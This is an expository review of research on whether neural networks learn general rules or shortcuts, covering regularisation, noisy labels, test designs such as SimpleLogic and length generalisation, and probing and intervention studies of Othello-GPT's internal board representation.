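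| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Matching parentheses | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two kinds of matching brackets | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested additions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| Fragment of English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

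The penalty made almost no difference for the two languages that only require comparing numbers of letters. It made a large difference for the last three, where the network also has to keep track of what is nested inside what. The description-length penalty kept the networks perfect or nearly perfect. It did less well in another experiment, in which the search could also change a network's structure. The network found for the fragment of English was less than half as long as the original but 2.0 percent worse than the optimum, and it ruled out some words that the grammar allows.

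Abudy and colleagues also continued training with gradient descent on the three languages where this was possible. The networks moved away from the perfect solution whether training used L1, L2 or no penalty. On matching parentheses, the excess test loss rose from 0.8 percent to 5.0 percent with L1 and 4.4 percent with L2, but only to 1.0 percent without a penalty. The experiment used one random seed and only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less.

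These results differ from those on modular addition, where weight decay led networks to the rule, because the two rules need parameters of different sizes. In modular addition, the waves need smaller parameters than thousands of stored answers do. Making all the scores smaller also doesn't change the network's answer, which is the one with the highest score. An LSTM that counts needs large parameters, and making them smaller causes it to gradually lose the count.

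The training data also matter. In modular addition, the memorised solution needs larger parameters with every new pair. In the a's and b's task, fewer than one in 2,000 strings has more than 21 a's, so counting badly beyond this point adds almost nothing to a network's training loss. A penalty on the size of the parameters therefore leads to the rule only if the rule needs smaller parameters than the approximations that fit the data. Description length better matches what we mean by a short rule, but so far only slow search methods can minimise it.

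### Rules with exceptions

Some data can't be predicted from a rule alone. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but the past tense of "go" is "went", and a model has to memorize this. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. Each example is a point in space whose coordinates are random numbers. The rule labels it plus or minus depending on which side of a fixed plane it lies. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follow the rule, and the rest, the "facts", are random, with plus and minus equally likely. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts. The model has to apply the rule to new points and also recall every fact.

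A model that has only the rule gets half of the coin-toss facts wrong, because a coin toss agrees with the rule half the time. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that makes about 50 errors. Such a model minimises its log loss by giving the rule's answer a probability of 95 percent, for an average loss of 0.29 bits per example. It can reduce this loss to zero by also memorising the exceptions, and ordinary training doesn't penalise the extra storage.

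A learner can't distinguish the facts from mistakes in the labels. An experimenter who cares only about new points should discourage the learner from fitting random labels, but one who also needs the facts can't do this, because it would also keep the learner from memorizing the facts.

Farné and colleagues calculated when a learner can do both. A linear model can't, because it has only one plane to adjust. They therefore looked at kernel regression, which predicts from a point's similarity to each of the training points. In their setting, only two properties of the similarity measure matter. Its linear part, of strength μ₁, captures the rule. Its non-linear part, of strength μ⋆, can store facts. With squared error as the loss, such a learner can recall every fact and still learn the rule as well as any similarity measure allows if

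μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This ratio is 0.94 when 10 percent of the labels are random, 1.45 at 20 percent and 5.28 at 50 percent, so more facts require a larger non-linear part. If that part is too small, the learner needs a penalty on its weights to learn the rule well, and the penalty makes it forget some of the facts. If that part is too large, the learner recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

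Even the best kernel eventually needs four times as many examples to halve its error on new points, while an ideal learner needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the ideal learner on the rule and also recall the facts. They repeated the experiment with photographs, using cats and dogs for the rule and cars with random labels for the facts. Kernels again showed a trade-off between learning the rule and recalling the facts, but it was much weaker in deep networks, which learn their own features from the data.

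### When most of the training answers are wrong

The modular addition networks that learned both the rule and its exceptions were trained with random answers for only 10 percent of their training pairs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised that share to as much as 80 percent. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of all pairs modulo 113. At the highest noise level, about 5,100 of the training answers were wrong and about 1,300 were right.

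Learning the rule barely lowers the training loss on these data. A model that has learned only the rule does best by giving the rule's answer a probability of 20 percent and splitting the rest evenly among the other 112 answers. Its loss is then about 6.2 bits per example, compared with 6.8 for pure guessing and almost zero for a network that has memorised every example.

The rule is still detectable in the data because the wrong answers are spread evenly. Each particular wrong answer has a probability of only 0.7 percent, and the right one is 28 times as likely. Liu and Lu's networks did learn the rule, but they seemed to fail on held-out pairs because the memorised noise interfered with their outputs. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The discarded frequencies could still reproduce much of the noise but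 were of little use on new pairs.

The filter picks out waves, but it doesn't put the rule into the network, because waves alone don't add numbers. For addition, the phase of each neuron's output wave must equal the sum of the phases of its two input waves, and in the trained networks it approximately did. In networks trained on subtraction, it was the difference. The filter doesn't impose either relation, so the networks must have learned them from the data.

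Liu and Lu also found that the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones at the very start of training. Earlier work had suggested that networks fit typical examples first, which is a common reason for stopping training early. Liu and Lu saw their result when training on all the examples at once in every step, and it also appeared with handwritten digits.

Once the networks were large enough to fit every training answer, making them larger generally improved their accuracy on new pairs or left it unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more and generalised less, but in their tasks memorising and generalising are rival ways to make the same prediction. When the data contains wrong answers, a network needs to use the rule for some examples and memorise others, and a larger network has more room for both. In smaller networks the two compete, and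 stronger weight decay can help by making it harder to memorise wrong answers.

Separating the rule from the noise is much harder without knowing what the rule looks like. Liu and Lu tried ranking the neurons by their largest possible effect on the output and keeping only the strongest. This improved accuracy when there was little noise, but far less than the frequency filter did, because the rule was spread over many neurons that also stored wrong answers.

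## Designing data on which the rule and the shortcut disagree

Suppose an experimenter trains a network only on right triangles whose legs, a and b, are nearly equal, with b at most 1 percent longer than a. The hypotenuse is then always close to 1.414 × a. For legs of 5 and 5.05, this shortcut gives 7.07, and the true value is 7.11. A held-out test set from the same source contains only such triangles, so the shortcut is never off by more than about half a percent, however large the test set is. For legs of 5 and 12, the shortcut gives 7.07 instead of 13.

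Other formulas also fit these triangles. Multiplying the sum of the legs by 0.7071 is accurate to about one part in 80,000 on the training data, but for legs of 5 and 12 it gives 12.02 instead of 13. Testing on larger triangles of the same shape wouldn't reveal the error in either formula, or in a ReLU network that extrapolates linearly. The test has to change whatever the suspected shortcut depends on, which here is the shape.

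### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly argue that a language model's loss doesn't determine which model training produces, even if the model reaches the lowest possible loss on held-out data. They call this non-identifiability. They trained a transformer on strings such as aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. Then they gave the network openings such as abaa, which break the second rule but can still satisfy the first if two b's follow. Such openings never occur in the training data, so how the network continues them doesn't affect its training or test loss.

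The network made the numbers equal in 43.7 percent of cases. Reizinger and colleagues trained two other networks with additional examples of such openings, one with helpful examples and the other with misleading ones. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers equal. The training strings don't determine what should follow abaa, so 43.7 percent isn't really a failure. To test for a rule, an experimenter needs inputs for which the rule gives an answer, as Pythagoras's theorem does for legs of 5 and 12.

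Rare inputs cause almost the same problem as impossible ones. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) consider two rules for comparing a pair of whole numbers. One checks whether the left number is greater than the right, and the other checks whether it is greater or equal. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair in 1,048,576 if each number has 20 bits. The paper proves that with fewer than 524,288 random examples, any learner will get at least one of the two rules wrong with a probability of at least a quarter. A random test of 10,000 pairs has a 99 percent chance of containing no equal numbers, but an experimenter who thinks of this case can distinguish the rules by including one such pair.

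### Conflicting cues and withheld combinations

Psychologists distinguish between rule-based learners, which decide using as few features as possible, and exemplar-based learners, which compare a new case with remembered ones on every feature. A lookup table that returns the nearest entry is exemplar-based. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed three training sets to tell these learners apart. In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The test object is always a green circle.

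| Training set | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

With conflicting cues, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. In the zero-shot set, only colour predicts the name, and both a rule-based and an exemplar-based learner should answer "dax". Partial exposure adds a purple circle. The rule-based learner can still explain every example by colour, but for the exemplar-based learner, the green circle is now as similar to the purple circle as to the green diamond. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure exemplar-based learning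 by how much accuracy drops from zero shot to partial exposure.

They applied this to film reviews, using a small LSTM that classified them as positive or negative. The presence of the word "film" replaced shape. The network was right on 84 percent of the test reviews when no training review contained the word. When the word appeared in training, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1 percent. An exemplar-based learner with no preference between the features should get about half right, so the word must also have been easier for the network to use than the sentiment. Its accuracy of 19.7 percent with conflicting cues also suggests this.

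Photographs of faces gave similar results. A network trained to recognise men, without any pictures of blond men, correctly classified 60 percent of blond men. Removing blond women from the training data as well raised that figure to 75 percent. A network that had learned a rule for recognising men would not be expected to improve when correctly labelled examples were removed. The overall correlation between sex and hair colour doesn't explain the result, because accuracy on blond men didn't drop when the training set had the same correlation but included some blond men.

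### Unseen symbols

Some rules apply to any objects. A network that has learned to judge whether two things are the same should be right about things it has never encountered, whereas a lookup table covers only familiar pairs. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, tested this with small ReLU networks. Each symbol was a list of d random numbers. The networks trained on pairs made from a fixed set of symbols and were tested on new symbols.

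Four ReLU units are enough to solve the task almost perfectly. Let s and t be the sums of the numbers in the two lists. The network computes

|s + t| − ρ|s − t|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical symbols, the second term is zero and the answer is right. For different symbols, it is right with a probability of (2/π) · arctan ρ, which is 94 percent for ρ = 10 and 99.4 percent for ρ = 100.

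The researchers used a scaling factor to control how much training changed the network's internal activity. When the activity changed a lot, the hidden units came to resemble the hand-built solution. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that five training symbols are then enough for about 97 percent accuracy on new symbols, for lists of any length. When the activity hardly changed, the network could only use statistical differences between the two kinds of pairs. For example, the sum of all the numbers varies more when the same list appears twice. The network then needed more training symbols for longer lists, at worst in proportion to the square of their length.

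A good score on new symbols is therefore stronger evidence that the network learned the rule if it trained on only a few symbols. The results were similar for pictures of random dots and of shapes made from five squares. When networks had to judge whether two ordinary photographs belonged to the same category, those whose activity changed most did worse, possibly because they overfitted.

### Longer sequences

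In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a transformer that could learn small artificial languages from a few examples in its input. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean repeating the previous disc three times, so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. The transformer was trained on many of these languages, but in all of them the words for operations produced between two and eight discs.

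In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) varied the number of repetitions. A learner with the rule "repeat n times" can handle any n. The network failed when n was 9, and also when n was 1, where it only had to return the disc unchanged. Between 2 and 8, its accuracy fell as n grew, in line with the lower frequency of longer lengths in training.

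Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new versions of the network on different selections of lengths. A version trained without operations producing four discs was unreliable at four, even though its training data included shorter and longer ones. This suggests that it had learned the lengths more or less separately. They expect that people would fill this gap easily, but haven't tested this. The original network was also sensitive to details that are irrelevant to the rule. On one type of phrase, its accuracy ranged from 16 to 62 percent depending on which colour was new.

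### The same problems, sampled differently

An experimenter can also keep the range of problems the same and change only how often each one occurs. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with SimpleLogic, a set of small logic problems. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is happy", and rules, such as "if happy and smart, then kind". The network has to decide whether another statement, such as "Alice is kind", follows.

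Forward chaining solves every problem. This procedure applies each rule whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. A problem's depth is the number of rounds it needs, from zero to six. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They first set its parameters by hand to perform forward chaining, one round per layer, and this version solved every problem. So if a trained BERT fails, it can't be because the network is unable to represent the rule.

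They generated training problems in two ways. The rule-priority method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The label-priority method first decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a network that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get about half right:

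| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

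In the last row, the researchers trained the model on both kinds of problems, then changed the label-priority method slightly so that statements had more alternative proofs.

One shortcut was to count the rules, since a problem with more rules offers more ways to prove a statement. The statement followed in 92.7 percent of rule-priority problems with 80 rules, but in only 49.9 percent of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. Accuracy on label-priority problems of depth 6 rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. The network had been using the count, but the count was clearly not its only shortcut.

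Removing every shortcut this way is impractical. If a proportion p of the problems with some property have the answer "true", the experimenter has to discard most of those to make "true" and "false" equally common, and so has to start with about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 90.8 percent, which requires 5.5 times as many. Among problems that also have 58 rules of a particular average length, p is 99.1 percent, and the factor is 55.6.

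### Changes that restored generalisation

György and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a different transformer, which learned to write out each round of forward chaining before it answered. They trained it only on rule-priority problems, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on new ones and 99.9 percent on label-priority problems. The same transformer did much worse when it had to answer directly, so the written steps, not just the newer design, made the difference. With written steps, the network only has to learn to apply one rule at a time, instead of fitting up to six rounds into a single pass.

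György and colleagues showed their network what the steps should look like, but this isn't always necessary. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) covers a task that a network can solve by following a chain link by link. The training examples needed at most four steps, yet the trained transformer solved every test example, including those that needed eleven.

A change in the input format can be enough for a network to add numbers longer than those it trained on. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists results from several groups. One network trained on 20-digit numbers, with the place of each digit marked to help it match up the digits to add. It got 97.9 percent of 100-digit additions right. Another group used similar marks and trained on 40 digits. Its network reached 99 percent accuracy at 100 digits with one method of encoding positions, but accuracy fell to zero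 with others.

### Failures that have another cause

A network's failure to add 100-digit numbers is weak evidence that it can't learn addition if changing the position encoding fixes the failure. Attention alone ignores the order of symbols, so designers usually add information about their positions. Longer inputs contain positions that never occurred in training. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers need different encodings for different tasks if they are to generalise to longer inputs. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) used test inputs about ten times as long as the longest training inputs. On one task, with training inputs of up to 31 symbols, one transformer design averaged 59.2 percent and another 90.6 percent. An experimenter should therefore try several encodings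 and designs before concluding that a network can't learn the rule.

A test can also avoid unfamiliar positions. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every input at 256 symbols and trained transformers to repeat ten numbers after a delay. The delay was between 15 and 25 symbols in training and took other values in the test. The networks were accurate within the training range and less accurate outside it, so unfamiliar positions can't fully explain such failures. The position encoding still mattered. RoPE, the standard choice for large language models, generalised worst, and a network with no explicit encoding generalised best. Nevermann and Gros suspect that the networks had trouble determining how far back to attend.

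Unseen symbols can cause a failure in a similar way. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and it often uses the same embedding to read the token and to output it. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems with written steps, then replaced the names with tokens that had never occurred in training. The standard transformer failed because it had learned never to output these tokens, and their embeddings had become so similar that it could hardly tell them apart.

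Weight decay helps to explain why the embeddings collapsed. For plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that each training step multiplies the distance between two unused embeddings by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the weight decay and η the learning rate. The other two quantities are r, a limit on the size of the network's final activity, and p, the highest probability that the network gives to either token. As the network learns not to output the tokens, p approaches zero and the distance keeps shrinking.

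As a control, the researchers kept all the embeddings at their random starting values, which contain no information about logic. Transformers trained this way generalised to new names, and did so better when they had a component for copying tokens from the input. This proves only that the training data were good enough for learning the rule, not that the original network had learned it, because the researchers had to train new networks.

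Long answers are also harder to get entirely right, even if a network is no worse at any single step. A network that gets each digit right 99 percent of the time will get all of a 100-digit answer right only 37 percent of the time. Nevermann and Gros avoided this problem by supplying the correct earlier symbols at each step and scoring only the next one.

As a control, Goodale and Mascarenhas included the right answer among the examples in the input, so the network only had to copy it. It still failed when the number of repetitions was below 2 or above 8. So its failure to repeat a disc nine times isn't enough to show that it couldn't infer the rule. But it also failed at n = 1, where the answer is a single disc, so length can't be the only problem.

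Sometimes a model fails simply because it never fit its training examples. Altabaa and colleagues found this with transformers trained on parity. We would learn nothing about generalisation from testing such a model on longer inputs, so it makes sense to check the training accuracy first.

### Successes that the training data explain

A network can answer test questions correctly without learning the rule if the training data contained the answers in another form. In modular addition, 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 have the same answer. If an experimenter trains on a random 30 percent of the pairs, about 30 percent of the held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs. A lookup table that ignores the order of the numbers gets all of these right. The experimenter can prevent this by putting both orders of each pair in the same set, either training or test.

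The overlap can be less obvious when a network learns several tasks. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) is about related tasks, such as adding two numbers and marking only where a carry occurs. According to Nevermann and Gros, transformers trained on short inputs for one task and longer inputs for a related one could also handle longer inputs on the first task. This is real generalisation from one task to another, but the network had already practised with inputs of that length. To test whether it can go beyond familiar lengths, the experimenter needs inputs longer than those in any of its training tasks.

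The BERT model trained on both kinds of SimpleLogic problems correctly answered 95.6 percent of new depth-6 problems from the same mixture. Its failure to learn forward chaining was clear only from the modified problems, on which it scored 55.2 percent. György and colleagues describe a similar cycle among AI developers, who find a benchmark on which their model does badly, add training data to fill the gap, and test again. A better score on the same benchmark is then weak evidence of how the model will do on the next one. A stronger test uses problems from a source that nobody has used for training or for choosing between models.

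It also helps to test the suspected shortcut on the same data. If the shortcut scores about as well as the network, the network's score is no evidence that it learned the rule.

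## Looking inside a network for the rule: the Othello experiments

Researchers can look inside a network to see how it gets its answers, even when a shortcut would score just as well. They found the algorithm for modular addition this way. The best-known attempt on a more complicated task uses the board game Othello, which has short rules but far too many possible games to memorise.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must enclose a straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then flip to that colour.

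In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in a list such as E3, D3, C5. Each of the 60 playable squares has its own symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4, that there is a board, or that discs change colour. In the main dataset of 20 million games, a computer chose the moves at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

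### Legal moves in new games

Li and colleagues checked whether the move the network rated most likely was legal in games it hadn't trained on. The move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the same network before training. A network trained on a much smaller set of human championship games had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

To see whether the network had memorised whole games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent. It can't have been looking up whole games, but it could have stored local patterns from them. Players can also place a disc on C5 later in the game, so the remaining games still contain lines of discs through that square. A network that had stored enough of these patterns could do as well on this test as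 one that had learned the rule.

The test is also lenient because it checks only the most likely move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. That total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained one for each of the 64 squares. Each probe took the 512 numbers that describe the network's activity after a given layer and predicted whether its square was black, white or empty. The correct answers for training came from the true boards, and Othello-GPT itself stayed unchanged.

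Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the 512 numbers, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time on the trained network and about 27 percent of the time on an untrained one, so training made little difference to their accuracy. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent on the trained network and 26.2 percent on the untrained one. The untrained network is an important control because its activity still carries information about the moves, from which a probe can work out part of the board.

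Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this result didn't convince her. If the activity were just a compressed list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from that list itself, without the network having done so. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning. The control weakens the objection, since the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network. But training might only have put the moves into a form that was easier for the probe to use.

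### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by changing the labels. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. The table shows the best accuracy in any layer:

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
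|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that point in the game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A simplified network shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number in its activity is +1 if the disc on D3 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black if the two numbers have the same sign and white if they have opposite signs. This is parity with two positions, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails even though the two numbers determine the answer, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine them.

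Mitchell's suspicion was partly right, because the original probes did some of the computation. But they only had to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it was, which is much simpler than working out the whole board from the moves. Mitchell says the linear result made her rethink her position, and that she and her collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

A probe may fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would miss this neuron, even though Newton's law uses the square.

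A successful probe can be misleading too if the quantity was already easy to get from the input, as a² + b² is for a network that receives a² and b². In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs can achieve without the computation in question. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the one on Othello, using a floor computed from the input alone. Some claims held up, while the input largely explained others. For Othello, a useful check is whether the network keeps track of flips, which the list of moves doesn't show directly. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The probes scored 97 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections.

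The way the network stores the board is also fairly compact. The linear probes need 192 separate directions in the network's activity, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. Their probe converts the activity into a matrix B and gives state c on square s the score

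rₛᵀ B f_c

A probe with 58 percent of the linear probes' parameters reached 99 percent accuracy, because all the squares can share the same three vectors for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

### Editing the board

A network may contain information that it never uses. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues ran interventions, in which researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted. They went through these steps:

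1. Choose a disc to flip, and work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
2. Adjust the network's activity in small steps until the probe reads the altered board.
3. Repeat this in each later layer, because those layers still receive information about the original board.
4. If N moves are legal on the altered board, take the network's N most likely moves and count how many are illegal and how many legal ones are missing.

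Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left its activity alone. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, such as ones with two separate groups of discs. On these, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Since no legal game leads to these boards, the network can't have found the right answers in a stored list.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc. When they removed a disc by adding the direction for "empty", the average was 0.02.

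In The Gradient, Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people calling out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. On the windowsill, the players find seeds laid out like the discs on their board. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The comparison illustrates the network's internal representation of the board well, but it doesn't explain how the network uses that representation to produce a move.

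### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three members of the original team, later proposed a precise definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. The world W (here, the game with its board) produces an input X (the list of moves) through an observation function α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into internal activity Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. The activity contains a world model M if there are simple functions φ and g such that, for every state w of the world,

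φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In Othello, φ gives the board state from the real game, and g is the probe that computes it from the network's activity. The equation requires the two results to match at least approximately. Researchers have to decide in advance which functions are simple enough to use for g, for example only linear ones. Otherwise g could work out the board itself, even if the network hadn't.

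Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can extract M from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can extract M from the output.
- It is *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by intervening.
- It is *causally complete* if M determines the whole output.

Othello-GPT's representation of empty squares isn't learned in this sense. Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can identify the empty squares. The representation of disc colours is learned, because flips depend on combinations of moves. It is also emergent, since a list of legal moves doesn't determine the colours of many discs, and the interventions show that it is causal.

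The network's internal board probably does not account for all of its move predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's legal moves were first correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Near the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use more than one method there.

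Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model only in terms of the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network can therefore have a world model in their sense without having learned the rules. In Othello, the rules determine how a move changes the board and which moves a board allows. A network could represent the board almost perfectly while handling both with long lists of special cases.

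The interventions can't rule this out. If the network compares its represented board with a list of local patterns, editing the board changes which patterns match, and so changes the predicted moves. The same happens on an impossible board, as long as its lines of discs are familiar.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, a group of student researchers followed up on Nanda's work by examining how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. As Mitchell describes it, they found many separate rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board, rather than a single short algorithm. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

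One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have flipped the discs beside it. It's wrong if the move flipped discs along another line but not in this row. Other neurons then have to outweigh the mistake. Together, the heuristics almost always produce the right board.

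The short way to compute the board is to replay the game, placing one disc at a time and flipping the enclosed ones. Othello-GPT can't do this within a single prediction, because each update depends on the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need 60 layers to make up to 60 updates in a row. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to use some other method. Its heuristics may therefore reflect the limits of the design more than a general tendency of training to miss short rules. A transformer that wrote out the board after every move would need to make only one update at a time, as with the written steps that helped on SimpleLogic.

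This excuse doesn't apply to the rule for legal moves, because the network can check all the squares at once. A short program would use the same check for every square and direction, looking for a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. The alternative is to store every such line separately. There are 960 of them, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of enclosed discs, or an average of 16 per square. Othello-GPT has more than 16,000 neurons, so it has plenty of room for the whole list.

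Mitchell compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets well without a simple underlying law. She notes that the heuristics couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 by 10 board, whereas the rules of Othello work on a board of any size. Testing this fairly would be hard, because Othello-GPT has no symbols for the extra squares.

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules more directly. They found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and can distinguish moves to an occupied square, moves that enclose nothing and moves out of turn. But a network that stored 960 lines could also separate legal from illegal moves, so the probe results don't show how Othello-GPT does it. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

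### How many neurons follow local rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network such local rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, where the network computes legal moves, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

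The network still predicted legal moves accurately when Singh and colleagues replaced these well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

The researchers also tested single patterns that make a move legal, such as a diagonal line of the empty square, one opposing disc and one of the player's own. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the pattern and measured the probability of the move. For squares outside the middle of the board, it fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of cases, compared with only 8 percent when the same move was legal because of a different line. The neurons do respond to particular lines, as the trees predict. But in the other 66 percent of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

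The figure of 913 may be too low, because four questions aren't enough to describe a line of five or more squares. But the trees may also miss things that aren't local rules. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis in which Jim Maar found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. The evidence so far suggests a mixture, with local rules accounting for a large share of the computation in the later layers.

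None of this casts doubt on the finding that the network represents the board. Singh and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the network's activity and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, no better than chance, so it doesn't seem to hold a second linear copy of the board.

### Seven other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The table shows the range of error rates for versions with no previous training on text:

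| Random games in training | Errors for the next move | Errors for the next two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| about 24 million | below 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |

The original result doesn't depend on one design, but it does require far more data than a person needs, since a person can learn the rules from a paragraph. Even with the full dataset, the models were much worse at predicting two moves at once. The error rate would be below 0.2 percent if each of the two predictions were as reliable as a single one. Training the models on text first usually made them worse.

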